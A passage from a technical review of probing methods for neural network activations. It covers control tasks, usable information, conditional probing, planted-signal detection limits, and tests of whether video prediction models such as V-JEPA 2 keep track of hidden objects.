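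They also object to control tasks. The best possible model for a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, because much of language, such as vocabulary, depends on it.

They acknowledge an awkward consequence of their own argument. If different sentences always produce different activations, a perfect probe could recover the sentence from the activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. We would therefore learn something about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. The same problem applies to the balls, because in a network that processes the whole clip together, even one with random weights, the activations after the screen will almost certainly differ at least slightly between a pass and a collision.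 A perfect probe could therefore identify the balls in nearly any such network.

Those who prefer simple probes reply that they want to measure how easily a property can be read, as Alain and Bengio's distinction between information and its form suggests. Pimentel and colleagues accept this goal as reasonable but point out that ease is hard to define and that counting a probe's layers doesn't define it. Description length is one possible definition. *Pareto Probing* (2020) takes a middle position by reporting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity, so that readers can see how much added complexity each increase in accuracy requires. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) does something similar for models that control robots, by training increasingly wide probes on both true and shuffled labels and checking whether the gap between them grows.

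Hewitt and Liang noticed that their multilayer probe often labeled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural names. They suspect that the probe read "looks plural" and "is a name" separately and combined them itself. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the multilayer probe was still more accurate overall, so a weaker probe would mislead more often.

To distinguish the balls, a network must combine separate facts. It could store where the lamp flashed and how many lanes there are without ever connecting them, and a multilayer probe would hide this by connecting them itself. A linear probe is therefore better for showing that the network has connected them. To claim that an activation contains nothing about which ball is which, a researcher needs the strongest probe available, because a linear probe can fail for many other reasons.

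A further weakness of selectivity is that the control score depends on the network as well as on the probe's capacity. When Li, Cotterell and Sachan ran the part-of-speech control on GPT-2, their linear probe scored 48.8 percent on the trained network and 35.8 percent on the untrained one, and a multilayer probe scored 69.6 and 45.7 percent. Random labels are evidently easier to learn when the network makes the words easy to recognise.

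With moving objects, low selectivity can be a sign that the network tracks the objects well. A word is part of the input at its own position, but a ball's starting place is no longer visible once the ball has come out from behind the screen. A probe on one activation can then beat chance on the control only if the network has kept some trace of where the ball started. A network that tagged each ball with its exact starting place would have a higher control score, and therefore lower selectivity, because it tracked the balls so well. Researchers should therefore report the control score alongside selectivity, as well as the control score for an untrained network.

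## Comparing the network with its input, and reading a score at chance

If the lamp were still glowing when the balls came out, a probe could find the right ball from the pixels alone, and we would learn little about the network from a high score on the activations. To check for this, we can train the same kind of probe on the network's input and compare the two scores. The comparison is easy to misread because, as Alain and Bengio noted, a network can put information about a scene in a more convenient form but can't add any.

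### What computation can and cannot add

A trained network's weights contain general knowledge, but they are the same for every clip, so they can't reveal which ball has the lamp in this one. Everything the activations contain about that has to come from the clip. The data-processing inequality makes this precise. If X is the clip, t(X) is anything the network computes from it, and Y is the label, then

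I(Y; t(X)) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I is mutual information. If the clip determines which ball has the lamp, it already contains the label's whole bit, and no activation can contain more.

Mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but any real reader learns far more from the plain text. They therefore define usable information, which counts only what a chosen family V of readouts can extract:

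H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y | X)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here f(Y | X) is the probability that a readout assigns to the correct label, and H_V(Y) is the same minimum for readouts that ignore X. If V contains every function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed spread of errors, usable information is proportional to R², so the score of a linear position probe already estimates it.

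In the earlier lamp example, p is +1 or −1 depending on the side of the flash, and q is +1 or −1 depending on the number of lanes. If the input contains p and q as separate numbers, logistic regression can only guess, so linear probes can use 0 bits. If a layer computes the product pq, a linear probe on that layer can use the whole bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both the input and the layer, but the network has created information that a linear probe can use.

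### Conditional probing

The simplest comparison subtracts the baseline's score from the layer's, but it can mislead when the input and the layer contain different parts of the answer. Suppose the lamp is still glowing after the screen in 80 percent of clips, and a layer records which ball has the lamp only in the other 20 percent. A probe on the current frame gets all the glowing clips right and guesses half the dark ones correctly, for a score of 90 percent, while a probe on the layer does the reverse and scores 60 percent. The difference is −30 points, even though the layer contains the information missing from the frame.

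Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe the baseline B in both cases and adding the activation h in only one:

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]).

Perf is the probe's score, and the zeros replace the activation. In the example, the probe scores 100 percent with both inputs and 90 percent with the baseline alone, so the layer contributes 10 percentage points.

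They applied this to ELMo, using individual word vectors as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's result from each layer's gave the first layer 0.20 bits more usable information about parts of speech than the word vectors, and the second layer 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits. About half of the apparent decline between the layers was therefore a loss of information that the word vectors already contained.

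The earlier warning about multilayer probes applies here too. Such a probe could itself connect a flash in the baseline frame with the number of lanes in the layer, and we would wrongly attribute that connection to the layer.

Adding inputs can also appear to help by chance. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) tested multilayer probes on synthetic data in which the added input contained nothing new. When probe versions were selected by accuracy, 11 of 20 runs still showed a gain. When they were selected by log loss, no run showed a gain, but the same comparison also missed a real signal of 0.007 bits in all 20 runs.

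### A dispute over video generators

Most video diffusion models, such as LTX-Video, remove noise from a latent, a compressed version of the video that a separate autoencoder computes. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) asked whether such models represent physics even when their videos violate it. To get activations for existing clips, they encoded each clip as a latent and ran the generation process backwards to noise in 100 steps. They averaged each transformer block's activations over all tokens and trained linear probes on these averages to classify clips from IntPhys and a similar benchmark, InfLevel, as physically possible or impossible.

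When the input was halfway to noise, probes on the smallest model, Wan, averaged 81.27 percent across blocks and benchmarks, compared with 71.36 percent for a version of V-JEPA 2. Wan's best block reached 88.9 percent. Linear probes on the latents scored 50 percent, which is chance. Esmati and colleagues concluded that the signal was absent from the latents and that the diffusion model constructed it.

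Other results suggest that the activations contain detailed physical information. Linear probes recovered a thrown ball's starting position with R² of at least 0.99 and its starting velocity with R² of at least 0.88. But the plausibility scores depended on the method. With 20 backward steps instead of 100, Wan's accuracy fell from 82 to 57 percent, although the model could still reconstruct the videos fairly well. On the harder *IntPhys 2*, all the models scored between roughly 55 and 68 percent.

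In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from three larger generators. Even with the cleanest input they tested, linear probes for gravity and launch angle had an R² 0.40 to 0.69 higher on the activations than on the input. But the data-processing inequality means that neither study can have found physical information that the models' inputs lacked. If a linear probe scores at chance on the input, that shows only that linear probes can't use the information there.

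Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, tested this on the latents of 360 IntPhys clips, computed with the Wan 2.1 autoencoder. Most of the readouts first averaged the latent within each cell of a four-by-four grid. One of these readouts then computed the absolute change in each cell between consecutive time steps, a nonlinear operation with no learned parameters, and passed the result to a linear classifier.

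| Readout of the latent | Per clip | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Average over time and space | 50.1 | 52.1 |
| Grid at every time step | 50.9 | 54.4 |
| Grid and signed changes | 52.8 | 52.2 |
| Absolute changes in the grid | 61.8 | 77.9 |
| Grid and absolute changes | 62.1 | 79.6 |
| Small trained temporal network | 50.4 | 53.9 |

(Scores are percentages. Per-clip accuracy measures how often the readout classifies a single clip correctly. Pairwise accuracy measures how often the possible clip scores higher than an impossible one from the same scene. Chance is 50 percent for both.)

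Linear readouts fail on IntPhys because of how it combines beginnings and endings. If the latent encodes the beginning and end of a clip separately, a linear readout gives each beginning a score, a or b, and each ending a score, c or d, and adds the two. The possible clips then score a + c and b + d, and the impossible ones score a + d and b + c. The readout correctly ranks a + c above a + d only if c is larger than d, and b + d above b + c only if d is larger than c. The other two comparisons conflict in the same way over a and b. Any linear readout that doesn't produce ties therefore gets exactly half of the comparisons right. Real latents mix neighbouring frames somewhat, so this result holds only approximately for them.

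Absolute changes avoid this problem when an object appears or vanishes in view. If a cell's value is 1 with the object and 0 without it, the signed change is +1 when the object appears and −1 when it vanishes. These average to zero, the same as for an object that stays. The absolute change is 1 in both impossible cases and 0 in both possible ones.

If the switch happened entirely behind a screen, the absolute changes would again split into a part for the beginning and a part for the end, and the readout would score 50 percent. The readout's success therefore suggests that many of the impossible events leave a visible trace between neighbouring time steps. The same readout would not help with the two balls, because changes between neighbouring frames can't connect an early flash with the number of lanes.

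Ghorbani's 78 percent and Esmati and colleagues' 81 percent are not comparable, because the first is a pairwise score and the second is per clip. Differences between scenes cancel out in a pairwise score but can lower a per-clip score. These differences may be one reason for the conflicting *IntPhys 2* results described earlier. The closest comparison is between the per-clip scores of 62 and 81 percent, but these cover different sets of benchmarks.

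Ghorbani is therefore right that the latent was not empty, and accepts that the transformer may make the signal considerably easier to read. "The network builds the signal" reasonably describes a change in the signal's form, but the evidence can't show that the network adds new information.

### What a generator's layers add to its own estimate

Ghorbani originally set out to find hidden knowledge in MDM and MotionDiffuse, two models that turn sentences into moving human skeletons. These models also remove noise in steps, and at each step they use their layers to compute an estimate of the finished motion. Conditional probing, with this estimate as the baseline, can test whether the layers contain information that the estimate doesn't yet show.

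In the usual comparison, the network seemed to hold more information about balance than the estimate did. A fifth of the way through generation, a linear probe on one version of MDM predicted the balance of the finished motion with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for a linear probe on the estimate. Ghorbani then tuned linear and multilayer readouts of both in the same way. The R² was 0.889 for the estimate, 0.863 for the layer, and 0.889 for the two together. Across all the models, adding a layer's activations to the estimate improved the score by at most 0.01, both for balance and for whether the body was in flight.

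The clear exception was how fast a body falls during a jump. In both versions of MDM, a layer raised R² by about 0.08, from 0.35 to 0.43 in one of them. The gain fell to about 0.04 two-fifths of the way through and below 0.02 by three-fifths. In MotionDiffuse, the gain was only 0.025, and it disappeared when Ghorbani refitted the readouts with a different validation split.

A gain of zero could also mean that the method was too weak to detect a real gain, so Ghorbani ran a positive control, a test with a signal known to be present. Ghorbani made the signal from the errors of the estimate's readout, mixed with enough noise that the best linear use of it would raise R² by 0.005. Ghorbani then added it to the layer's activations along a random direction and repeated the analysis. The measured gain for balance was 0.013, compared with 0.000 for the real layer.

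For flight, the same control showed that the ordinary ranking score, which was already about 0.97 out of 1, missed even a planted signal four times as large. A stricter score, which compared only motions from the same prompt at the same frame, detected the smallest planted signal. The finding that the layers add nothing about flight therefore depends on the stricter score.

Some outputs do contain less information than the network's layers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a language model answered "yes" in all 1,703 trials of a verification task, including 503 foils, so its answers gave no information about which cases were valid. A probe on its activations ranked a valid case above an invalid one 96 percent of the time. A one-word answer leaves out much more than a full estimate of the finished motion does.

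### Why a linear probe may score at chance

Suppose a linear probe for the lamp scores 50 percent on the ball that comes out on the right. At least five explanations are possible, and each requires a different check.

| Explanation | Check | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Too few clips | Add training clips and plant a signal | The score rises with more clips, and the probe misses weak planted signals |
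| Stored elsewhere | Probe other patches, time steps and layers | Another activation scores above chance |
| Nonlinear form | Use a multilayer probe or a fixed nonlinear operation | It beats chance on new clips |
| Tags that change from clip to clip | Use a pairwise probe | It beats chance although the label probe doesn't |
| Absent | Compare the activations for matched pairs | They are identical |

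The last check compares the activations directly, without a probe. If they are identical for both clips of every matched pair, they can't be used to tell which ball has the lamp. If they differ, the question stays open, because the difference may reflect only the number of lanes. In that case, saying that the information is absent can mean only that no readout found a signal above a certain size.

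A probe can miss information that is close to where the researcher looked. In Kneifl and colleagues' study, averaging the 1 to 2 percent of tokens around an object gave better readings than averaging all of them. The timing of the tokens also mattered. When they tried to read a ball's speed before a collision from tokens after it, the score in Wan was 67 percent of the score from tokens at the right time. In another model, Open-Sora, it was only 10 percent.

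For smooth physical quantities, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on a linear probe's error. The bound grows with the network's prediction error and with how strongly the quantity curves as the state changes, so a linear probe can fail on a strongly curved quantity even if the network predicts well. The bound doesn't cover the lamp label, which jumps between two values. The paper also warns that powerful readouts can hide a network's failure. In a supernova simulation that the networks predicted poorly, nonlinear probes and further training still gave high accuracy.

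A nonlinear probe can also fail because it has too little data. Ghorbani's small temporal network could in principle have computed the absolute changes itself, but it stayed near chance after training on about 290 clips. Similarly, in the motion study, a linear probe on 512 activations did worse than a balance score computed directly from the estimate until the probe had somewhere between 52 and 100 training prompts.

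A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that along one direction, activations average 0.25 standard deviations above the midpoint for the ball with the lamp and 0.25 below it for the other ball. A probe that used exactly this direction would be right 60 percent of the time. Now suppose that the direction has to be estimated from training clips, that the activations consist of 1,024 numbers that vary independently and equally, and that the probe uses the difference between the two class averages as its weights. It would be right only about 52 percent of the time with 600 training clips, and about 58 percent with 30,000. A study with 600 training clips could therefore easily report chance accuracy even when the signal is present.

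### Planting a signal of known size

Real activations are more complicated than those in that calculation, so the researcher has to measure what the probe can detect. One way is to plant a signal in the training, validation and test clips by adding 0.25 standard deviations along a random direction for balls with the lamp and subtracting the same amount for the others. The researcher then repeats the entire analysis, including the choice of layer and penalty. If the probe misses the planted signal, the original score at chance can't rule out a real signal of that size. Repeating this with several strengths and directions gives a detection limit to report with the score.

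*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), which compares networks at different points in training, checked a negative result by planting signals of several strengths. Its test became reliable only when the planted signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one in the real measurements, so the paper makes no claim about weaker signals.

A planted signal also shows only whether a probe can detect signals of that kind. To check a pairwise probe, the researcher can randomly assign the tags +v and −v to the two balls in each clip, then add each ball's tag to its activations both before and after the screen. The label probe should stay at chance, and the pairwise probe should detect the signal if it is strong enough. If the pairwise probe misses it, the probe may have too many weights for the number of clips.

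### Directions that steer although the standard readout misses them

Changing a network's activations can affect its output even when a readout finds nothing in them. Nadaf studied function vectors, each of which is the difference between a language model's average activation with examples of a task and its average activation without them. Adding such a vector to the activations can make the model perform the task without examples. Nadaf compared this steering with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to earlier activations to see which words it would predict from them. The lens involves no training, so it is a different test from a linear probe.

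In 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, steering worked even though the lens recovered almost nothing. Nadaf had expected steering to fail in such cases. The clearest was naming a country's capital with Llama 3.1 8B, where steering was 88 percent accurate but the right answer was among the lens's top ten predictions only 5.6 percent of the time.

The contrast makes sense because the vector appears to carry an instruction, such as "name the capital", while the lens tests for the answer, such as "Paris". Nadaf added the vector at an early layer, so many later layers could still compute the answer. The scoring may also have widened the gap. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, but the lens had to predict the right token immediately.

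A trained multilayer probe recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, so in those cases the information was present in a form the lens couldn't decode. Three of the other five concerned the colours of objects, where the flawed test described earlier leaves the question open. In the remaining two, steering worked but none of Nadaf's readouts recovered the answer, though a different probe or more data might.

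By contrast, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering is unlikely to work at a layer where a nonlinear readout does much better than a linear one. Nadaf's results don't directly contradict this, because steering often worked best at layers where the answer wasn't readable.

The best direction for probing a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it, even when the concept is easy to probe and to steer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models and found that they differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. So if a lamp probe fails, it is still worth swapping the two balls' activations to see whether the network's predictions change.

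## Following a hidden object into the network's own predictions

The probes described so far mostly read a ball's activation after the ball has come out from behind the screen. The obvious way to follow the ball while it is out of sight is to train a new probe at every time step and plot the scores. Even if every probe beats chance, the scores don't show that the network carries one record of the ball from beginning to end.

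### Why a new probe at each time step is not enough

Suppose a network describes each ball with two numbers. While the balls are in view, the numbers are (1, 0) for the ball with the lamp and (−1, 0) for the other. Behind the screen the code changes to (0, 1) and (0, −1), and when the balls come out it changes back. A linear probe trained at any one stage gets every ball right at that stage. At the other stages, the same probes score as follows (in percent):

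| Probe trained on activations from | Tested before the screen | Tested behind it | Tested after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the screen | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Behind it | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| After it | 100 | 50 | 100 |

Training a new probe at every stage gives only the scores on the diagonal, from top left to bottom right. Those scores would be just as perfect if the code had never changed, so only the other scores, from probes tested at a stage they weren't trained on, can distinguish one lasting code from two.

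Real networks also change their codes over time. *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy* describes classifiers trained at each time step of a deep network's response. Classifiers from early steps worked only on neighboring steps, while those from later steps worked over a wider window but failed on the early steps.

Even at a single time step, a good probe score does not show how the network encodes the property. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a linear probe can succeed when the activations combine many different nonlinear functions of the input, most of which are unrelated to the property. With a wide enough variety of functions, some weighted sum will match almost any smooth property. The paper therefore recommends reporting both a probe's accuracy and how well it transfers to other conditions.

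### Training on visible balls and testing on hidden ones

A stronger test is to train one probe while the balls are in view, freeze its weights, and apply it to the balls behind the screen. The label can still be "has the lamp", as long as the lamp is dark in every frame that supplies activations. The visible balls should appear in many places and at many times, so that the probe doesn't learn position instead of identity.

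This test also guards against a probe that does the tracking itself. The probe was trained only on visible balls, so it could not have learned a rule for what happens behind a screen. If it works there anyway, the network must code hidden and visible balls in much the same way. That doesn't prove that the network keeps a record, because it may have access to the frames that show the ball.

The full test trains a probe at every time step and tests each probe at every time step, which gives a larger version of the table above. A block of high scores means that one format lasts for that period, while high scores only near the diagonal mean that the format keeps changing. High scores far from the diagonal may reflect either a stable code or one that has become active again, as *Decoding Analyses Show Dynamic Waxing and Waning of Event-Related Potentials* explains for brain recordings. In the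 small table, the high scores in the corners come from a code that returns. A score well below chance means that the probe consistently gives the wrong answer, perhaps because the activation now represents something else.

*The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* points out that a failure to transfer, seen as a low score off the diagonal, implies a different format only if the noise is stable over time. Suppose that, while the balls are visible, their activations lie 2 standard deviations on either side of the threshold along the probe's direction. The probe is then right 98 percent of the time. If that distance shrinks to 0.25 standard deviations when the balls are behind the screen, the score falls to 60 percent, although the direction hasn't changed.

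Now suppose the distance stays at 2, but every activation behind the screen shifts by 3 standard deviations in the same direction, perhaps because the patch now shows a screen instead of a ball. The probe labels nearly everything "lamp" and scores about 58 percent. A new threshold would bring it back to 98 percent. A ranking score is therefore worth reporting as well, since it doesn't depend on the threshold.

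### Visible and imagined positions in the human brain

Neuroscientists have used this test on people. Robinson, Grootswagers and colleagues (2020), in *Overlapping neural representations for the position of visible and imagined objects*, recorded electrical activity with 64 scalp electrodes while a black disc jumped between six places around the centre of a screen. They analysed the recordings of 16 people.

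In the training sequences, the disc appeared in different places in random order, so its current place gave no clue to the place before or after. In the main task, it moved steadily clockwise or anticlockwise for four to six steps and then vanished. Participants imagined it continuing for another four to six steps, each marked by a tone. A disc then appeared, and they judged whether it was in the right place, one step behind or one step ahead. They did this well, so they must have followed the disc after it vanished.

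Robinson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on only the random sequences to tell pairs of places apart, then tested them on the visible and imagined steps of the main task. For visible discs, accuracy rose above chance about 76 milliseconds after the disc appeared and peaked at 152 milliseconds. For imagined discs, it rose above chance only at about 152 milliseconds and stayed low. The classifiers showed little sign of being able to separate neighbouring places.

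Those figures come from the diagonal of the table, where the training and test times match. Elsewhere in the table, imagined places were easiest to read at about the moment of the tone, using classifiers trained on activity more than 300 milliseconds after a visible disc had appeared. The brain apparently anticipated each place by activating a code from a fairly late stage of vision. Later in each step, accuracy dropped below chance, probably because the activity already matched the next place in the sequence.

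The random training order was essential. When Robinson and colleagues trained and tested within the predictable sequences instead, accuracy was above chance at every moment, because any trace of the previous step also predicts the current one. The same problem could arise with the balls behind the screen if they always move at one speed.

Even with this control, the shared code may partly reflect attention, since people attend to where they expect the disc to be. The task also involved only one disc, so nobody had to remember which one it was. *Object Position But Not Identity* (2025) says that earlier imaging studies, including *The nature of neural object representations during dynamic occlusion* by Teichmann, Moerel and colleagues (2022), found that a hidden object's position was readable but its identity was not. "Identity" there seems to mean an object's appearance.

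### From hidden times to predicted activations

Researchers can probe a video model's predictions as well as its activations for frames it has received. Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues (2023) did this in *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation*, using a version of the video game Pong in which a screen hid the ball for about 0.9 seconds before it reached the paddle. Monkeys had played the game while researchers recorded from their frontal cortex. Nayebi and colleagues gave various networks the frames in which the ball was visible, then ran them without input while the ball was hidden.

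A linear readout of the networks' states then estimated the ball's position and velocity. For the best networks, these estimates were nearly as accurate as those from the same kind of readout of the monkeys' neurons, even though none of the networks had been trained on Pong. The best networks combined an encoder trained on video, either VC-1 or R3M, with a simple recurrent network that forecast the encoder's next activation. They also predicted the neurons' responses with a score of 46 to 49 percent, compared with 19 to 25 percent when the last visible activation replaced the forecast. FitVid, which predicts pixels, forecast a ball that stayed still.

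Nayebi and colleagues fitted their readout to the period when the ball was hidden. Their result shows that the forecasts contained the ball's position in some linear form, though possibly not the same form as when the ball is visible.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, test for this difference in models that predict how an action will change a scene. They pair the activations before and after each action in two versions. The real version takes both from encoded frames, while the predicted version replaces the second with the model's forecast. They train one probe on each version to recover the action, then test both probes on both versions.

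In some models, the probe trained on forecasts recovered the action easily from other forecasts but did much worse on real changes. The model receives the action as an input, so a trace of it can pass straight into the forecast without being converted into the action's real effect. Chen and colleagues used small multilayer probes, but a linear probe can pick up such a trace too. A forecast can also carry a trace of a hidden ball, since the predictor receives the frames that show the ball before it disappears.

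The remedy is to train the probe on real activations and apply it unchanged to predicted ones. *ALPS* (2026) does this for forecasts one to five steps ahead. It uses one frozen probe per encoder and task, which allows a fair comparison of all models that predict that encoder's activations.

### A ball that drops out of V-JEPA 2's predictions

V-JEPA's predictor learns to fill in the activations for parts of a video hidden during training. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) measured the model's "surprise" at an event by the distance between the predicted and actual activations. The impossible clip produced the greater surprise in 98 percent of IntPhys pairs, many of which test object permanence.

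In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar directly tested whether the successor model, V-JEPA 2, keeps a hidden object in its predictions. They rendered clips of a ball rolling along a row at constant speed. At a certain frame, the ball either continues or vanishes. The two versions, or worlds, are identical up to that frame and afterwards differ only in the strip along the ball's path.

Xie and Alanwar then removed the tokens for that strip from the encoder's input, from the critical frame onwards. Without those tokens, the two worlds give the model exactly the same input, so the predictor makes the same prediction for both. No probe could use that prediction to distinguish the worlds, so they instead encoded both worlds in full and counted the ball as present if the prediction was closer to the encoding of the world that contains it. They did this at each time step (two frames, or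 0.27 seconds) for 60 scenes.

A yes-or-no decision hides how close the call was, so they also computed a signed distance. If ẑ is the prediction, and z₁ and z₀ are the encodings with and without the ball, it is

e = (‖ẑ − z₀‖ − ‖ẑ − z₁‖) / ‖z₁ − z₀‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute differences. For example, if the two encodings are 10 apart, and the prediction is 12 from the empty world and 11.6 from the world with the ball, then e = 0.04. The prediction is a poor match for both worlds but slightly closer to the one with the ball.

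For the middle-sized of the three V-JEPA 2 models, the ball counted as present in 92 percent of scenes at the first hidden step and in 0 percent one step later, 0.27 seconds after it disappeared. The share fell from 58 to 0 percent in the smallest model and from 98 to 17 percent in the largest. When no ball had ever been drawn, one still counted as present in 30 percent of the middle-sized model's scenes at the first step, so some of the initial 92 percent reflects a bias in the readout.

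Results were better for a ball that had stopped before it was hidden. From about half a second on, the middle-sized model's predictions favoured the ball's presence in an average of 41 percent of scenes, compared with never more than 7 percent in the matching control without a ball. But copying the last visible activations would have scored 98 percent.

The fall from 92 to 0 percent overstates how much the prediction changed. The average signed distance e for the moving ball went from +0.014 to −0.030, which is on the wrong side of the dividing line but above the −0.094 of the control with no ball. The prediction therefore still contained a trace of the ball, which faded slowly and remained measurable at every step up to 3.5 seconds.

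The result also depends on how much of the frame is hidden. In the main test, nearly all of the frame around the ball's path stayed visible, whereas V-JEPA 2 was trained with about 90 percent of the frame hidden. When Xie and Alanwar hid the ball's path in a similar way and also removed 90 percent of the surroundings, the middle-sized model kept the ball for 1.1 seconds. The other two still lost it at once. The predictor may fill the gap with whatever surrounds it at that moment when much of the surroundings is visible, and use earlier frames only when it has little else to use. Consistent with this, showing the ball again in the last four frames of a clip changed the prediction only for the step next to them.

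### Two probes that seem to disagree

The encoder represents the ball, so the failure can't be explained by a missing representation there. A linear probe on the encoder's activations detected a visible ball with a score of 1.00, even when the ball was only 4 pixels in radius. The earlier closed-box result also supports this, since a probe on the box's tokens could read its contents with a score of at least 0.91.

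Xie and Alanwar probed the predictor using scenes in which the box opens again. They removed the tokens for the opened box and had the predictor fill them in. They then applied the probe trained on the encoder's activations to these predictions, without retraining it. They also trained a new probe on the predictions to separate clips with a ball from clips of a control condition. The table gives the results for the middle-sized model, with the rule of the closest world for comparison.

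| Readout of the prediction | Moving ball, 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 2.93 s | Ball in moving box, 0.53 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest world | 92 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Encoder's probe, unchanged | 68 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| New probe, ball against control | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

(The first two rows give the percentage of scenes in which the readout found a ball. The last row gives the percentage of held-out clips that the new probe classified correctly. Times are seconds since the ball was last visible or since the box closed.)

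When a ball had been in a box for half a second, the encoder's probe found it in only 2 percent of the predictions, while the new probe was right every time. These results are compatible because the encoder's probe detects a ball in the form that the encoder uses for a visible one, but the new probe can use any consistent difference between the two kinds of clip.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number in an activation is the encoder's code for "ball here", with 1 for a ball and 0 for none, and the encoder's probe classifies anything above 0.5 as a ball. For the predictions, we can take this number from Xie and Alanwar's measurements. Half a second after the box closed, the predictions lay on average 35 percent of the way from the empty world to the world with the ball. For a box that had never held a ball, the figure was 23 percent. Let the second number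 be 1 if a ball rolled into the box earlier and 0 if not. The prediction is then (0.35, 1) with a ball and (0.23, 0) without. The encoder's probe classifies both as an empty box, but a new probe can separate them perfectly using the second number.

The new probe's success is unsurprising, because the clips with a ball look different from the control clips before the box closes, and the predictor receives those frames. Some trace of that difference is likely to reach its output, just as a trace of the action did in the models that Chen and colleagues tested. A perfect score from a new probe therefore doesn't establish that the predictor forecasts a ball in the box.

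The encoder's probe could, however, be too strict. In the example, the first number is also slightly higher for the box with a ball, so a lower threshold might separate the clips along the original direction. A ranking score for the unchanged probe would show how much of the failure comes from the threshold. Xie and Alanwar accept that whether "permanence" refers to the decision or the trace is a matter of choice. They emphasise the decision because it is what a user of the model's predictions would get.

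### What the exit control adds

The never-shown control, a box that never held a ball, detects a predictor that fills every box by default. But a predictor might also add a ball to the box merely because one appeared somewhere in the clip. The exit control tests for this with a ball that rolls along the same row but leaves the frame exactly when the box closes. If the predictor still puts a ball in the box, it isn't following the ball.

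The exit control made the difference for Cosmos, a model from the chip company Nvidia that predicts video as a sequence of tokens. Xie and Alanwar measured its memory of the ball as

[ln P(ball) − ln P(no ball)] in the main clip − [ln P(ball) − ln P(no ball)] in the control clip,

where the probabilities refer to the tokens for the box when it opens. They tested 30 scenes per condition.

| Box | Time hidden | Against a box that never held a ball | Against a ball that left the frame |
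|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 |
| Moving | 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 |
| Moving | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 |

A value of +20.7 means that the relative probability of a ball was about a billion times higher than in the control, although this ratio is a product over many tokens. Cosmos passes both tests for the stationary box. For the moving box, the results suggest a clear memory of the ball when compared with the never-shown control, but not when compared with the exit control. Cosmos apparently gave a higher probability to a ball somewhere in the scene, but did not link the ball to the box that had carried it away. Xie and Alanwar have no explanation for the clearly negative value in the last row.

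V-JEPA 2's predictor learned a similar shortcut when trained on videos of real hands closing. In some training clips, a coin had been added to the open palm, and in the others the hand never held one. In testing, the predictor predicted a coin in 75 percent of clips where the hand still held one, but also in 100 percent of clips where the coin had been removed before the hand closed. It had learned to predict a coin if the hand had held one earlier. After further training that included removed coins and also adjusted the encoder, the model distinguished all three cases (coin held, coin removed and no coin) on eight held-out events.

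### What retraining changed

The predictor can learn to keep a ball in a box. Xie and Alanwar trained it for 3,000 more steps on rendered scenes of balls entering boxes, without changing the encoder. For a moving box, the share of scenes in which the ball counted as present rose from at most 5 percent to 100 percent at every delay up to 2.93 seconds. Both controls stayed at 0 percent. With natural video in the background, which was absent from training, the share was 85 to 97 percent.

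They describe what the predictor learned as a prior, or default expectation. In the test with a ball on an open row, the retrained predictor's output still favoured the ball being present in 65 to 100 percent of scenes for 1.6 seconds, even when the end of the clip showed the ball was gone.

A different kind of retraining led the predictor to keep the ball, but usually in the wrong place. After training on natural video with regions hidden from some moment until the end of the clip, it kept a moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds. Xie and Alanwar then added a third world, in which the ball stops where it was last seen. After 0.8 seconds, 77 percent of the predictions were closest to that world, and only 18 percent were closest to the world in which the ball kept moving.

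Retraining also showed that a benchmark score is weak evidence that a network keeps track of hidden objects. The training with boxes raised the middle-sized model's accuracy on IntPhys from 84.2 to 93.3 percent. But similar training without the box-filling task raised it to 94.3 percent, and a predictor trained that way did not keep a ball in a closed box. Even training on scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame raised the score to 88.7 percent.

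All the main curves come from one style of rendered scene, with a single row and a single speed. Xie and Alanwar did not run the two-world test on real videos of one object passing behind another. They also did not include a model with built-in memory to show what a perfect result on this test would look like. The retrained predictors learned from scenes made by the same renderer as the test scenes. The findings cover the original V-JEPA 2 predictors, but not V-JEPA 2.1 or the version that plans robot actions.

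### Objects that leave the camera's view

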